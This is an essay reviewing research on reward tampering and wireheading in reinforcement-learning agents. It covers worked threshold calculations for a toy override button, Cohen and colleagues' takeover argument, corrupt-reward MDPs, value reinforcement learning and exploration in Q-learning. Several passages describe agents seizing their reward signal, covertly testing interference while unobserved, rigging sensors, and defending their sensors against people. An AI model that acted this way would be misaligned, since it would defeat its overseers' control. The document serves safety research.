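In the terminal example, let p be the agent's belief that the override works. If it works, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, as before. If it doesn't, pressing the button has no effect, and a screen shows the result at once. The reward at the workstation is 0.8 either way.

At γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 80, and going to a terminal where the override works is worth 97.03. Suppose first that failure costs only the walk back. The agent then loses four steps (leave, walk on, press, go back) and resumes work, which is worth 0.99⁴ × 80, or 76.85. It goes to the terminal if

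97.03p + 76.85(1 − p) > 80

which is true when p exceeds about 0.156. The agent stands to gain 17.03 and to lose 3.15, so it accepts odds of more than five to one against. The screen helps, because the agent can turn back at once. Without it, the agent would have to wait a step to see whether any reward arrived, and the threshold would be 0.187.

Now suppose that failure ends all reward, for instance because an alarm goes off and someone dismantles the agent. Then the trip is worth only 97.03p, and the agent goes when p exceeds about 0.824. This is close to the 0.833 from Ring and Orseau's formula, since both calculations give a failed attempt no value.

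| Discount factor | Belief needed if failure costs the walk back | Belief needed if failure ends all reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.721 | 0.933 |
| 0.99 | 0.156 | 0.824 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.802 |

Patience affects the columns differently. When the agent can recover from a failure, the threshold is roughly 16 × (1 − γ) for discount factors near 1. It shrinks toward zero because the test uses only a few steps of work, however patient the agent is, while the benefit lasts as long as the agent cares about. When failure is final, the agent risks its entire future on the attempt, and a longer future increases what it could lose as much as what it could gain. The threshold never falls below 0.8.

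An agent whose belief is below the threshold works on the first step. It learns nothing about the override by working, so it faces the same choice with the same belief on every later step and works forever. An agent just above the threshold leaves on the first step. At γ = 0.99, an agent with p = 0.15 never tampers and an agent with p = 0.16 leaves at once, even though they have nearly the same beliefs and have seen identical data.

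Like the impatient agent with γ = 0.9, the agent with p = 0.15 holds back only because it is far from the override. At the terminal, it would give up much less reward to run the test, so the recoverable threshold drops to about 0.038.

### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues rest their argument on six assumptions about advanced agents, some of which AIXI satisfies by construction. They assume that the agent is at least as good as a person at generating hypotheses about its environment. For example, an agent that talks with a depressed patient could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming hypotheses about what causes the depression. AIXI meets this assumption because it starts with every computable hypothesis. They also assume that the agent understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts rationally on that understanding, which is close to a definition of Bayes-optimality.

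Critics object that an agent can understand how its reward arises without wanting it, just as a person can predict that a drug would feel good and still not take it. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to trained systems, whose goals depend on how training shaped them. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition maximizes expected reward. Designers can also deliberately violate the assumption of rational learning by building agents that imitate people or that avoid risks a Bayes-optimal agent would take.

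A more vulnerable assumption is that the agent has no large bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the signal. This is false for some agents. An agent that has seen only chess boards can explain its rewards with a short program in which winning games produces reward. To explain them by the signal, it would need a program that also contains a computer, a simulated board and a memory cell. Cohen and colleagues accept that whether the assumption holds depends on the setting. It is more plausible for an agent that does useful work in the physical world, because its model already contains computers and cameras, and singling out one of them takes comparatively little extra description.

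In the terminal example, a "large" bias may need to be only a few bits. Suppose that the shortest program in which the override works is k bits longer than the shortest one in which it fails, and that no other programs matter. Then p = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). At γ = 0.99 with a recoverable failure, the agent goes to the terminal if k is 2 (p = 0.2) but not if k is 3 (p = 0.111). If failure ends all reward, the program with the working override has to be at least 3 bits *shorter* for the agent to go. The choice of programming language for the prior can easily shift program lengths by more than this. However, a long planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can outweigh a much larger penalty. With a penalty of 20 bits, a recoverable test is still worthwhile if the horizon is longer than about 17 million steps, which is about six and a half months for an agent that acts once a second.

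Cohen and colleagues also assume that a test is possible and would lose the agent little reward under either hypothesis. The second assumption fails if the agent believes that any interference would permanently end its rewards, as in the final column of the table. But the agent chooses which test to run. It could cover the camera for a second while the operator is at lunch, or wait for a power cut and observe the effect on its reward. To rule out testing, the designers would have to make every possible test lose the agent a lot of reward, or at least make the agent believe that they had.

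The remaining assumptions concern whether the agent would succeed. One is that an agent with enough actions available can probably achieve something if nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules it out. This puts the burden of proof on the designer, which is reasonable for a safety argument but is weaker evidence that the agent would succeed. The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents in any winnable contest, including one against people who want to restore the camera's view. This assumption matters for the conclusion that tampering would be catastrophic, but an agent can decide to run a test even if the assumption is false.

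The researchers reach this conclusion by reasoning much as Ring and Orseau did about survival. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the argument for the public, Cohen says that the agent can always use more energy to build a more secure fortress around its sensors, and always will. In the terminal example, once the override is on, a 0.1% chance per step that someone switches it off for good lowers the value of the agent's future from 100 to about 91. The agent would give up as much as nine steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. But each further improvement in security adds less value, and discounting makes the total at stake finite. An agent would go to any lengths only if it had a very long horizon or could get resources by giving up very little reward, and it would also have to be able to defeat everyone who objects.

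### Agents that stop exploring

The agent that works forever below its threshold is a simple example of a known weakness of AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results by Orseau and by Leike and Hutter showing that AIXI may never discover the best policy, even though it is optimal on average under its prior. With a badly chosen prior, AIXI keeps following some policy π forever, even if π is not optimal, as long as the reward from π is not too low.

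A theorist can construct such a prior by giving a large weight to the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as the agent follows π, but that any deviation ends all reward for good. While the agent follows π, this hypothesis fits the data as well as the truth does, so its weight never falls relative to the truth. The same thing happens in the terminal example with a fatal failure, where an 18% belief that leaving the workstation for the override ends all reward is enough to keep the agent at work, even if it is 82% confident that the override would increase its reward.

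Ring and Orseau found the same weakness in the agent that seeks only to survive. In their example, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. This agent stops exploring, although a proof about a similar agent in the same paper requires a well-explored environment.

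AIXI has a built-in source of such fears. Some of the programs among its hypotheses eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the probability lost in this way as the agent's estimate that it will die, and proves that for a reward maximizer, dying is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. AIXI may keep assigning a high probability of death to actions it does not take. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent that discounts steeply can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance each time that everything ends. The safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter doubt, though, that the lost probability tends to match any real chance of death, and propose treating it as ignorance instead.

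*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) is more optimistic about exploration. In this paper's account, AIXI's planning includes a drive to reduce its uncertainty, and its exhaustive look-ahead implicitly solves the problem of exploring. The two accounts are compatible because AIXI values information correctly by its own beliefs, and its prior may lead it to expect that a particular experiment would lose more reward than the information would gain. The drive to reduce uncertainty is a general reason to expect curiosity about the reward process, but it does not guarantee that a given agent will ever press a given button.

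To be useful to a designer who fears tampering, a "bad" prior would have to single out tampering. A general fear of deviating also stops the agent from discovering a better way to do its job. But a prior that associates disaster with tampering in particular requires the designer to describe tampering in advance.

### Pessimism and short episodes

Pessimism has a similar effect without an altered prior. A pessimistic agent keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, for example the most probable ones that together cover 95% of its belief, and judges each policy by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. In the terminal example, it works forever unless p exceeds 0.95. At any lower p, the set still includes the hypothesis that the override fails, under which leaving is worth at most 76.85, compared with 80 for staying.

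This agent is not Bayes-optimal, since it passes up trips with a higher expected reward. It is as reluctant to try a promising new tool as to try the override. The protection also ends once the agent has good evidence that tampering works, because no hypothesis in its set then predicts failure. Cohen, who worked on the theory of pessimistic agents, told Hear This Idea that he was finding it tricky to make the approach work in practice.

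A short horizon also discourages tampering, as it does in a known environment. If the terminal example runs for N steps without discounting and a failed attempt loses only the time spent walking back, the agent tampers only if it believes tampering will work with probability above 16/(N + 1). That threshold is 0.158 for 100 steps and 0.5 for 31 steps.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with physical isolation because they expect AIXI to eventually hijack its reward. Their agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, so the agent's rewards are settled before its actions can affect the outside world, and it gains nothing from power there. It explores by sometimes letting a human mentor choose its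 actions, more often when it expects to learn more.

They prove that the agent eventually reaches at least the human mentor's level of reward. They also prove that it eventually plans with a model in which the outside world is irrelevant to its reward, with a probability that can be brought close to 1 by adjusting the prior. The proof requires that accurate models of this kind take less memory than accurate models in which the outside world affects reward. They offer only informal arguments about the period before then. The result also doesn't cover everything inside the room, where the agent may still find it easier to convince the operator than to be right.

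### Simulations of AIXI-like agents

Approximations of AIXI have also tampered in very small worlds. *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration, contains a gridworld with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can alter its sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number JavaScript can handle safely.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) extended the demonstration in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, using grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares. In one version, the tile changed the reward function so that every state earned the maximum. In two others, the reward depended on what the agent saw, and the tile made it see a source of reward wherever it went, by replacing either its observations or the function that generates them. The simulated agents tampered in every version, though not on every run, because an agent with limited computing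 power sometimes failed to notice the opportunity. With a long enough planning horizon, they tampered consistently.

These agents knew the position of every square in advance except the one with the ordinary source of reward. The simulations therefore test whether an agent can plan a route to a known opportunity to tamper, but provide little evidence on whether an uncertain agent would look for one. The size of the reward for tampering also makes the outcome less informative. If the override in the terminal example gave a reward of 10¹⁶ per step, the agent would risk losing all future reward for a chance of about 1 in 12 quadrillion that the override worked. If the override's reward were capped at 1, as in Ring and Orseau's model, the agent would need to be 82% sure that it worked.

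## Does being uncertain about the intended reward remove the incentive?

A designer could also build a Bayesian agent that values the intended reward and treats observed reward only as evidence about it. Such an agent has no incentive to produce a signal that it knows to be false. It may still tamper by mistake if it believes a false signal is accurate.

In the terminal example, suppose the agent knows that the override breaks the link between observed and intended reward, and places no value on standing at a terminal in itself. At γ = 0.99, working is worth 80, pressing the button and coming straight back is worth 76.85, and pressing it and staying is worth 0, so the agent works. Unlike the impatient reward maximizer, it also walks back to work from anywhere else, at any discount factor above zero. It leaves the terminal if someone else has already switched the override on, whereas an agent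 that optimizes its current reward function would stay.

Let q be the agent's probability that the overridden signal is still accurate, meaning that the designer values the agent's presence at the terminal at 1 per step, and suppose the agent can never check. Going to the terminal and staying is then worth 97.03q, so the agent presses the button when q exceeds about 0.824. Receiving the reward doesn't change q, because the agent would see a 1 whether or not the signal was accurate. The threshold is the same as for the observed-reward maximizer that would be dismantled if the override failed, because staying at a false signal forever loses as much intended reward as being dismantled.

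Being able to check which reward is intended makes a large difference to what the agent does. Suppose the agent, before leaving the workstation, can spend one step without reward asking a supervisor who always answers truthfully. Asking is worth 0.99 × [97.03q + 80(1 − q)], which is more than either working or leaving at once if q is between about 0.047 and 0.988. An agent with q = 0.9 would press the button if it couldn't ask, but if it can, it asks first and then goes back to work.

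### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this problem in general. Their corrupt-reward MDP, on which REALab is based, adds a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(intended reward in s)

In the terminal example, C turns every reward into 1 while the override is on and leaves rewards unchanged otherwise. The definition covers gaming as well as tampering, since it includes any mismatch between the two rewards. The measure of an agent's performance is its regret, the intended reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which environment it was in.

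Without some restriction on C, no agent can do well in the worst case. The "no free lunch" theorem assumes that every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, with rewards between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every intended reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function cancels the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. In the mirror image of the terminal example, working is worth 0.2 to the designer and everything that was worth 0 is worth 1. Because the agent can't distinguish the two environments, it behaves the same way in both, and its average intended reward in one is 1 minus its average in the other.

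This is unsurprising, because if anything can be corrupt, observed reward gives no information about intended reward. More surprisingly, the agent can still fail under generous restrictions. Suppose that at most two states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high intended reward. An agent that values intended reward explores all the states and then settles in the one that looks best given its prior. But the same observations could come from an environment where that state has the lowest intended reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has an intended reward of 1. With ten such states, the agent would get an intended reward of 0.1 per step forever instead of 1. This can happen under nearly every prior, because it only requires the agent to have a single favorite state after exploring.

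The theorem concerns the worst case. The agent still does as well as possible on average according to its own beliefs, and a good prior may make the bad environment very unlikely. But the result shows that valuing intended reward is not enough to protect an agent from a corrupt state. Such an agent would leave the state if someone explained the corruption to it, but nobody does. An observed-reward maximizer would stay even with the explanation.

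Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues also consider a quantilizing agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If corrupt states are rare among these, the agent will probably avoid them. The researchers tested this in a small gridworld with four uncorrupted tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm averaged 0.009 in intended reward, and a quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.765. With only one uncorrupted tile, the same quantilizing agent averaged 0.049. In the terminal example, it would choose the workstation or the override with equal probability.

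### Evidence from other states

A standard reinforcement learner finds out a state's reward only by being in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward, the agent never gets evidence that the reward is wrong. People, by contrast, can learn in the kitchen that standing in the shower all day is a bad idea. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of feedback decoupled, because the agent can receive information about one state while in another.

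They give an example with two states, each worth either 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. A standard learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. This rules out only the possibility that the first is worth 1 and the second 0, which would require both states to be corrupt. Suppose instead that the agent can see both states' rewards from each state, and that from both it sees 0 for the first and 1 for the second. It then knows that these are the intended rewards, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

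More generally, suppose at most n states are corrupt. The agent can learn the entire intended reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe, such as the workstation with the truthful supervisor, or from more than 2n different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. The average regret of an agent that values intended reward then falls to zero over time.

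The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what the feedback is about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but less so for a supervisor with a systematic bias, who would give the same wrong answer everywhere, so voting would not correct the error.

### A cooperative agent that misreads its user

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an agent act in the same environment and pursue the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent infers it from her actions. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues constructed a counterexample to some researchers' informal argument that such an agent would have no incentive to corrupt its observations because it uses them only as evidence.

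The agent can move to either of two states, or wait and let the person act. The person prefers state 1. In state 2, she always tries to leave and succeeds half the time, but a sensory fault makes the agent see her trying to stay. In state 1, her choice has no effect on what happens next, so the agent learns nothing about her preferences from watching her there.

Two explanations fit everything the agent sees. Either she prefers state 2 but manages to stay there only half the time, or she prefers state 1 and the agent's senses are faulty in state 2. Let c be the agent's prior probability that they are faulty. Its observations never change c, because both explanations predict them equally well. If the preferred state is worth 1 per step and the other 0, staying in state 2 is worth 1 − c per step and staying in state 1 is worth c. An agent that thinks its senses have a 40% chance of being faulty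 therefore chooses state 2 and stays there forever.

The agent doesn't intend to deceive itself, but it ends up where a reward maximizer would, in a state that looks good because of a fault. The example is more contrived than those of the shower and the terminal, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than standard ones. The example would also fail if the person's choices in state 1 had some effect, because the agent could then see what she wanted while in a state where its senses worked.

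### Restricting what the agent does to its evidence

The simplest way to learn the intended reward is to assume that every observed reward is accurate. Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that does this behaves exactly like one that maximizes observed reward. The agent starts with a set of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns an intended reward to every state. When it observes reward r in some state, it keeps only the candidates that assign r to that state, so its estimate of the intended reward always equals the observed reward.

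In the chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. An undecided position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor report 1, it treats the report as evidence that rules out the first hypothesis. Losing then has a value of 1, so the agent throws the game.

The proposed remedy, value reinforcement learning, restricts the agent's actions. The agent's model of the world predicts what reward the sensor will report in each state, and its beliefs about the intended reward predict what an unrigged sensor would report. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions give the same probability to every possible reward in every state that might result. If the agent rigs the sensor, a reward of 1 is certain under the first prediction but has probability 1/3 under the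 second, so the agent may not rig it. Without rigging, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent keeps playing.

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering. The rule is also stricter than a comparison of expected values. Without the rule, an agent at the workstation with q = 0.9 would press the button. The rule forbids this because the sensor is certain to report 1, while an accurate one would do so with probability 0.9.

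For the rule to work, the two predictions must agree wherever the sensor is honest, and the agent must have at least one permitted action. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the agent's beliefs on a few states that the designer knows to be honest. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, two such states were enough. Under most settings the rule then permitted only honest states, while an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a rigged sensor. The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions for later work. They also assume that rewards stay honest unless the agent deliberately interferes. The rule does permit some interference. For example, it lets the agent fix its sensor at 0 in an undecided chess position, but the agent gains nothing because an honest sensor would also report 0.

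### Putting the intended reward out of reach

In direct learning, such as CIRL, the agent's objective is the intended reward function itself, and anything the user tells it is only data about that function. Everitt and colleagues model this function as a fixed fact that no action affects, so by definition the agent can't tamper with it. The agent can still influence the data, but they show that its only reason to do so is to make the data more informative about the intended reward. This result requires the same three assumptions as for current-reward optimization, applied to the data instead of the settings.

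In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to her as soon as possible, finds out she wants diamonds, and collects them. It ignores sources it considers untrustworthy. But wanting information can also cause problems, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences.

Alternatively, the agent can optimize a counterfactual reward function, the one that would exist now if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy all along. In the gridworld, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent learns how the user updates the reward function, predicts that she would have made it reward diamonds under this policy, and goes to collect diamonds. In the terminal example, the harmless policy is to keep working. Under that policy the override would be off, so the counterfactual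 function gives no reward for standing at the terminal, and pressing the button doesn't change that function.

The method relies on the user's updates following a stable pattern that the agent can learn and apply to the imagined case. The agent may also ignore real corrections if the user is responding to a problem that would never have come up under the harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a direct or counterfactual learner should at least not resist changes to its learning process, so that the user can switch it to plain current-reward optimization if something goes wrong.

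### False inputs and modelled states

Even a perfect reward function can give the wrong reward if its inputs are wrong. Everitt and colleagues treat the inputs as a function of the state and some settings, such as what is in front of the camera lens. Some variation is harmless, since a robot has to be able to turn its head. The agent tampers with the inputs when it pushes the settings outside the range the designer intended, as when it tapes pictures of diamonds to the lens.

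Input tampering is harder to rule out than changes to the reward program. An agent can run the program on an imagined input to see what reward it would give, but there is no easy way to find out what a camera would show in an imagined situation. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep it clear, because it also needs the camera to see, but it doesn't have this reason if their cameras are separate.

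In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's entire history into account could solve the problem. In the gridworld with the taped pictures, it could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step right and then stops. But a designer who knows exactly which actions to reward could just program the agent to take them.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. His main example has three hidden variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. The agent sees two of them and earns utility by matching the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but then it would miss breaks in the pattern and guess less accurately, so it leaves its observations alone. Accurate observations are useful to this agent because they help it estimate the variable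 its utility depends on.

This reason for honesty is weaker in a deterministic environment because, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it. Hibbard's approach also requires the designer to describe the valuable part of the world before the agent has learned its model, and the description must later match the right part. He supports the idea with examples, not a general proof. Everitt and Hutter give a utility function over states that still gives the agent an incentive to tamper, because it assigns value to what the sensor reports.

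In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but adds that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most modelling errors make an agent worse at everything and may show up in testing, but if an error makes a worthless state look valuable, the agent will plan to reach that state.

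Everitt and colleagues analyze a version in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. A change in the agent's model can cause the reward function to misread those beliefs. For example, one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function would then reward the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may protect its current model from updates.

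### Rewards that require an experiment

An agent can also pursue a reward that it never perceives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see what each ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs a ball. Such an agent can estimate its reward only by experimenting, which may take significant time or resources.

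Some rewards can't be learned from any experiment. In Kosoy's example, one hidden state is worth 1 and another 0, the two look identical forever, and the agent doesn't know which of two actions leads to which state. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards only to states defined by their observable consequences, meaning the probabilities of everything the agent might see under every possible course of action. She proves that if such a reward function is continuous and treats a mixture of states like a lottery between them, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. If the experiments don't take too long and the agent can always see which state it is in, its average regret approaches zero as it becomes more patient.

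Defining a state's reward as the expected result of an experiment that starts there handles rewards that are hard to observe, but it doesn't by itself prevent tampering. If the agent can rig the experiment's scales beforehand, a state with rigged scales gets a high reward.

### Who supplies the link?

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent can't learn the intended reward without a rule linking it to the evidence. For direct learning, the rule gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible intended reward function. An agent can correct most of its model by comparing predictions with observations, but it never observes the intended reward, so, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the designer has to specify this rule. One suggestion is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally to pursue the task. But this assumption fails in the most important case,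 when the agent has tampered with the data, because tampered data need not look like a rational user's choices.

Designers who knew the exact link would hardly need the agent to be uncertain. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues note that designers could then define an uncorrupted reward function directly. Everitt and Hutter make a similar point and fear that the link is too hard to define in most cases, because designers can't easily tell from an agent's internal representation of the world whether it has modified its sensors. Counterfactual reward functions don't require designers to specify this link, but, like the other remedies, they depend on a different choice by the designer.

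| Remedy | What the designer must get right | An error that brings tampering back |
|---|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | Beliefs about intended reward, calibrated on honest states | One of the "honest" states was rigged |
| Direct learning | The rule linking data to intended reward | The rule treats tampered data as the user's wishes |
| Counterfactual reward function | The harmless policy | The policy itself manipulates the user |
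| Utility over modelled states | A description of what is valuable in the agent's model | The description also fits something the agent can fake |
| Imperceptible rewards | The experiment and how to score it | The agent can rig the experiment in advance |

In the terminal example, the designer's rule, represented by q, can be badly wrong without doing any harm. The correct value of q is 0, and the agent keeps working until q exceeds 0.824. If the rule treats every signal as honest, q is 1 and the agent presses the button, just as an observed-reward maximizer would.

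This tolerance depends on the override's possible reward being only slightly higher than the reward for honest work. If an honest signal could mean that the terminal was worth 10 per step, a q of 8.2% would be enough to make tampering worthwhile, and at 100 per step, 0.82% would be enough. A cap on the possible intended reward therefore makes the design more robust. Having more ways to tamper also increases the risk. If an agent has 20 ways to tamper, and the designer's rule has an independent 5% chance of overrating each one enough to make it worthwhile, there is a 64% chance that at least one is worthwhile, and a capable planner will find it if one exists.

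The objection refutes the claim that uncertainty alone removes the incentive. It is weaker when the agent can cross-check its evidence, because the designer then needs to know only that certain states are safe, or that corrupt ones are rare. If the agent can ask the truthful supervisor, a rule that sets q at 0.95 does no lasting damage, because the agent asks and learns that the signal is false. If the rule sets q at 0.99, the agent is too confident to spend a step asking and goes straight to the terminal. The supervisor's answer is also evidence, and the agent will ask for it only if the answer is worth having under the designer's rule.

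## What does training settle if tampering states are never visited?

Training settles how an agent acts in the situations it has encountered. If these never include the tampering states, the reward for tampering has no influence on what the agent learns. An agent that would press the override at the first opportunity earns the same reward during training as one that never would. The best-known guarantees that a learning algorithm finds the optimal policy don't apply here, because they assume that the agent tries every action in every state.

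### When Q-learning finds the optimal policy

Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, does by trial and error what value iteration does by calculation. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. The entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will get if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each step, the algorithm updates the entry for the action just taken:

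new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in s′]

Here r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Every other entry keeps its old value.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard convergence theorem. With finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes for each entry satisfy two conditions. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move away from any starting value, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random variation averages out. A step size of 1/n for the nth update of an entry satisfies both. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first condition already requires the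 agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, because finitely many step sizes of at most 1 can't add up to infinity.

In the terminal example at γ = 0.99, a Q-learner that satisfies these conditions ends up at the override, because the optimal policy goes there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the role of exploration is to ensure identification. Without exploration, many policies fit the agent's experience equally well.

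Suppose the door between the corridor and the terminal is locked throughout training, so an agent that tries to walk on stays in the corridor and gets no reward. Training can then settle only that the agent works at the workstation and goes back from the corridor. Four policies do both and differ only at the terminal. All four are worth 80 from the workstation and 79.2 from the corridor. But if someone later places the agent at the terminal with the override off, the policy that presses the button and stays collects 99, the one that presses and then leaves collects 78.4, and the two that go straight back collect 79.2. More training with the door locked would not reveal which of these policies the agent has.

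If someone unlocks the door, all four agents still turn back in the corridor, as they learned to do when it was locked. They reach the terminal only if something else brings them there, such as a colleague who carries them or a new floor plan. Training doesn't settle what they would do at the terminal, but this is harmless as long as their surroundings stay the same and their learned behavior keeps them away.

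### Finding the override by accident

Few designers lock every door, so an agent may come across the override while exploring. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. In the terminal example, suppose that the agent has learned to work, and to go back to work from anywhere else, but that on each step it has a 0.05 chance of doing the opposite. (With two actions per state, this corresponds to ε = 0.1.) To press the button, it must depart from its policy three times in a row. For a chance p per step, the average wait is

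(1/p³ − 1)/(1 − p)

which comes to about 8,400 steps for p = 0.05. An agent that acts once a second would press the button for the first time after about two hours and twenty minutes.

One press doesn't change the agent's usual behavior, because the press itself gives no reward and the reward for staying has to propagate back through the table on later visits. But each stage of learning makes the next one easier. Once the agent has learned to press the button whenever it is at the terminal, two departures in a row are enough to get it there, which takes about 420 steps on average. After it has also learned to walk on from the corridor, it needs only one departure, which takes 20 steps on average. If exploration continues at the same rate, an agent that trains forever will find the override and learn to go there.

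Random actions lose reward, so designers often reduce exploration over time. Suppose that the chance of a departure at step t is 1/(2t). It never reaches zero, and the expected number of departures grows without limit, although slowly, with about seven in the first million steps. The probability of departures at steps t, t + 1 and t + 2 is

1/(2t) × 1/(2(t + 1)) × 1/(2(t + 2))

and the sum of this over all t is 1/32. The probability that the agent ever presses the button is therefore at most 1/32, even if training lasts forever. By the same method, the probability that it ever reaches the terminal is at most 1/4.

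*Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) allows exploration to decline over time, and the guarantee still holds as long as the agent visits every state infinitely often. One way to ensure this is to count visits to each state separately and make the chance of a departure 1/(2n) on the nth visit to the current state. An agent that has rarely been in the corridor is then still quite likely to walk on from there, and it will press the button infinitely many times. But reaching the button can take a very long time. Under this schedule, the agent leaves the workstation only about ten times, on average, in its first 270 million steps there. The theorem covers both this agent and the one that presses after 8,400 steps, so it is little help in predicting what either will have done by the end of a real training run.

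### The value of an untried press

*Reward Machines* (2020) explains that Q-learning can use experience that another policy generated. A designer could therefore train an agent entirely on logs. Suppose the logs come from human employees who worked, wandered down the corridor and sometimes reached the terminal, but always turned back without pressing the button. The table's entry for pressing the button then keeps its starting value, q, however many times the algorithm goes through the logs.

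The other entries adjust to q. If the agent rates pressing as the best action at the terminal, it values walking on from the corridor at 0.99q and leaving the workstation at 0.99²q. Working is worth 80, so the agent leaves for the terminal when q exceeds about 81.6. In the corridor it walks on when q exceeds 80, and at the terminal it presses the button when q exceeds 79.2. With a starting value of 0 it always works, and with a starting value of 100 it leaves at once. It would do the same if the button were broken, because its behavior depends on the starting value, which the designer may have chosen without thinking about the terminal.

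Some designers choose high starting values so that the agent tries each action until that action's estimate comes down. Suppose an agent learns from its own experience and every entry starts at 100. The step size is 1, which is acceptable because nothing in this environment is random. The agent always takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties in favor of working or going back. Without taking any random actions, it first presses the button on step 14, and it stays at the terminal from step 24 onward. If every entry starts at 0, the same agent never leaves its workstation.

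High starting values work less well when the agent can't see its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where an agent sees what coins are worth only after pushing a button, and receives negative rewards in the meantime. The coins count whether or not the agent sees their value, so the best policy is to ignore the button and collect the large coin, but the agent has to push the button to learn this. An optimistic Q-learner fails at this task. An agent that has to give up some reward to check its intended reward faces a similar problem, and high starting values might not get it to check.

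A table is impractical for large environments, so most designers use neural networks. In a network, updates for other actions also change the value of an untried action, because the actions share parameters.

### What a policy gradient can reinforce

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, lets the agent act for an episode and then, for each action a it took in a state s, changes the policy's parameters by

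α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the discounted reward from that point on, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action. The gradient, ∇, points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Actions that did better than the baseline become more probable, and those that did worse become less so.

The update contains terms only for actions the agent took, so an action it never took contributes nothing, however much reward that action would have brought. The exact gradient of expected reward includes untried actions, weighted by their probability, but an algorithm that learns from samples includes an action only once the agent has taken it. Until then, the action can become more likely only indirectly, because the alternatives did badly or because it shares parameters with an action that did well.

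In the terminal example, suppose an agent has a 5% chance of leaving the workstation, a baseline of 80, a step size of 0.1 and a separate adjustable preference for each action in each state. A trip that turns around in the corridor, with a return of 78.4, lowers the chance of leaving to about 3.7%. A trip that ends with the override on permanently, with a return of 97.03, raises it from 5% to about 57%. So every trip that stops short of the button makes the agent less likely to find it, but a single successful trip could make the agent more likely to leave than to work.

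### Turner's argument that real agents won't explore tampering

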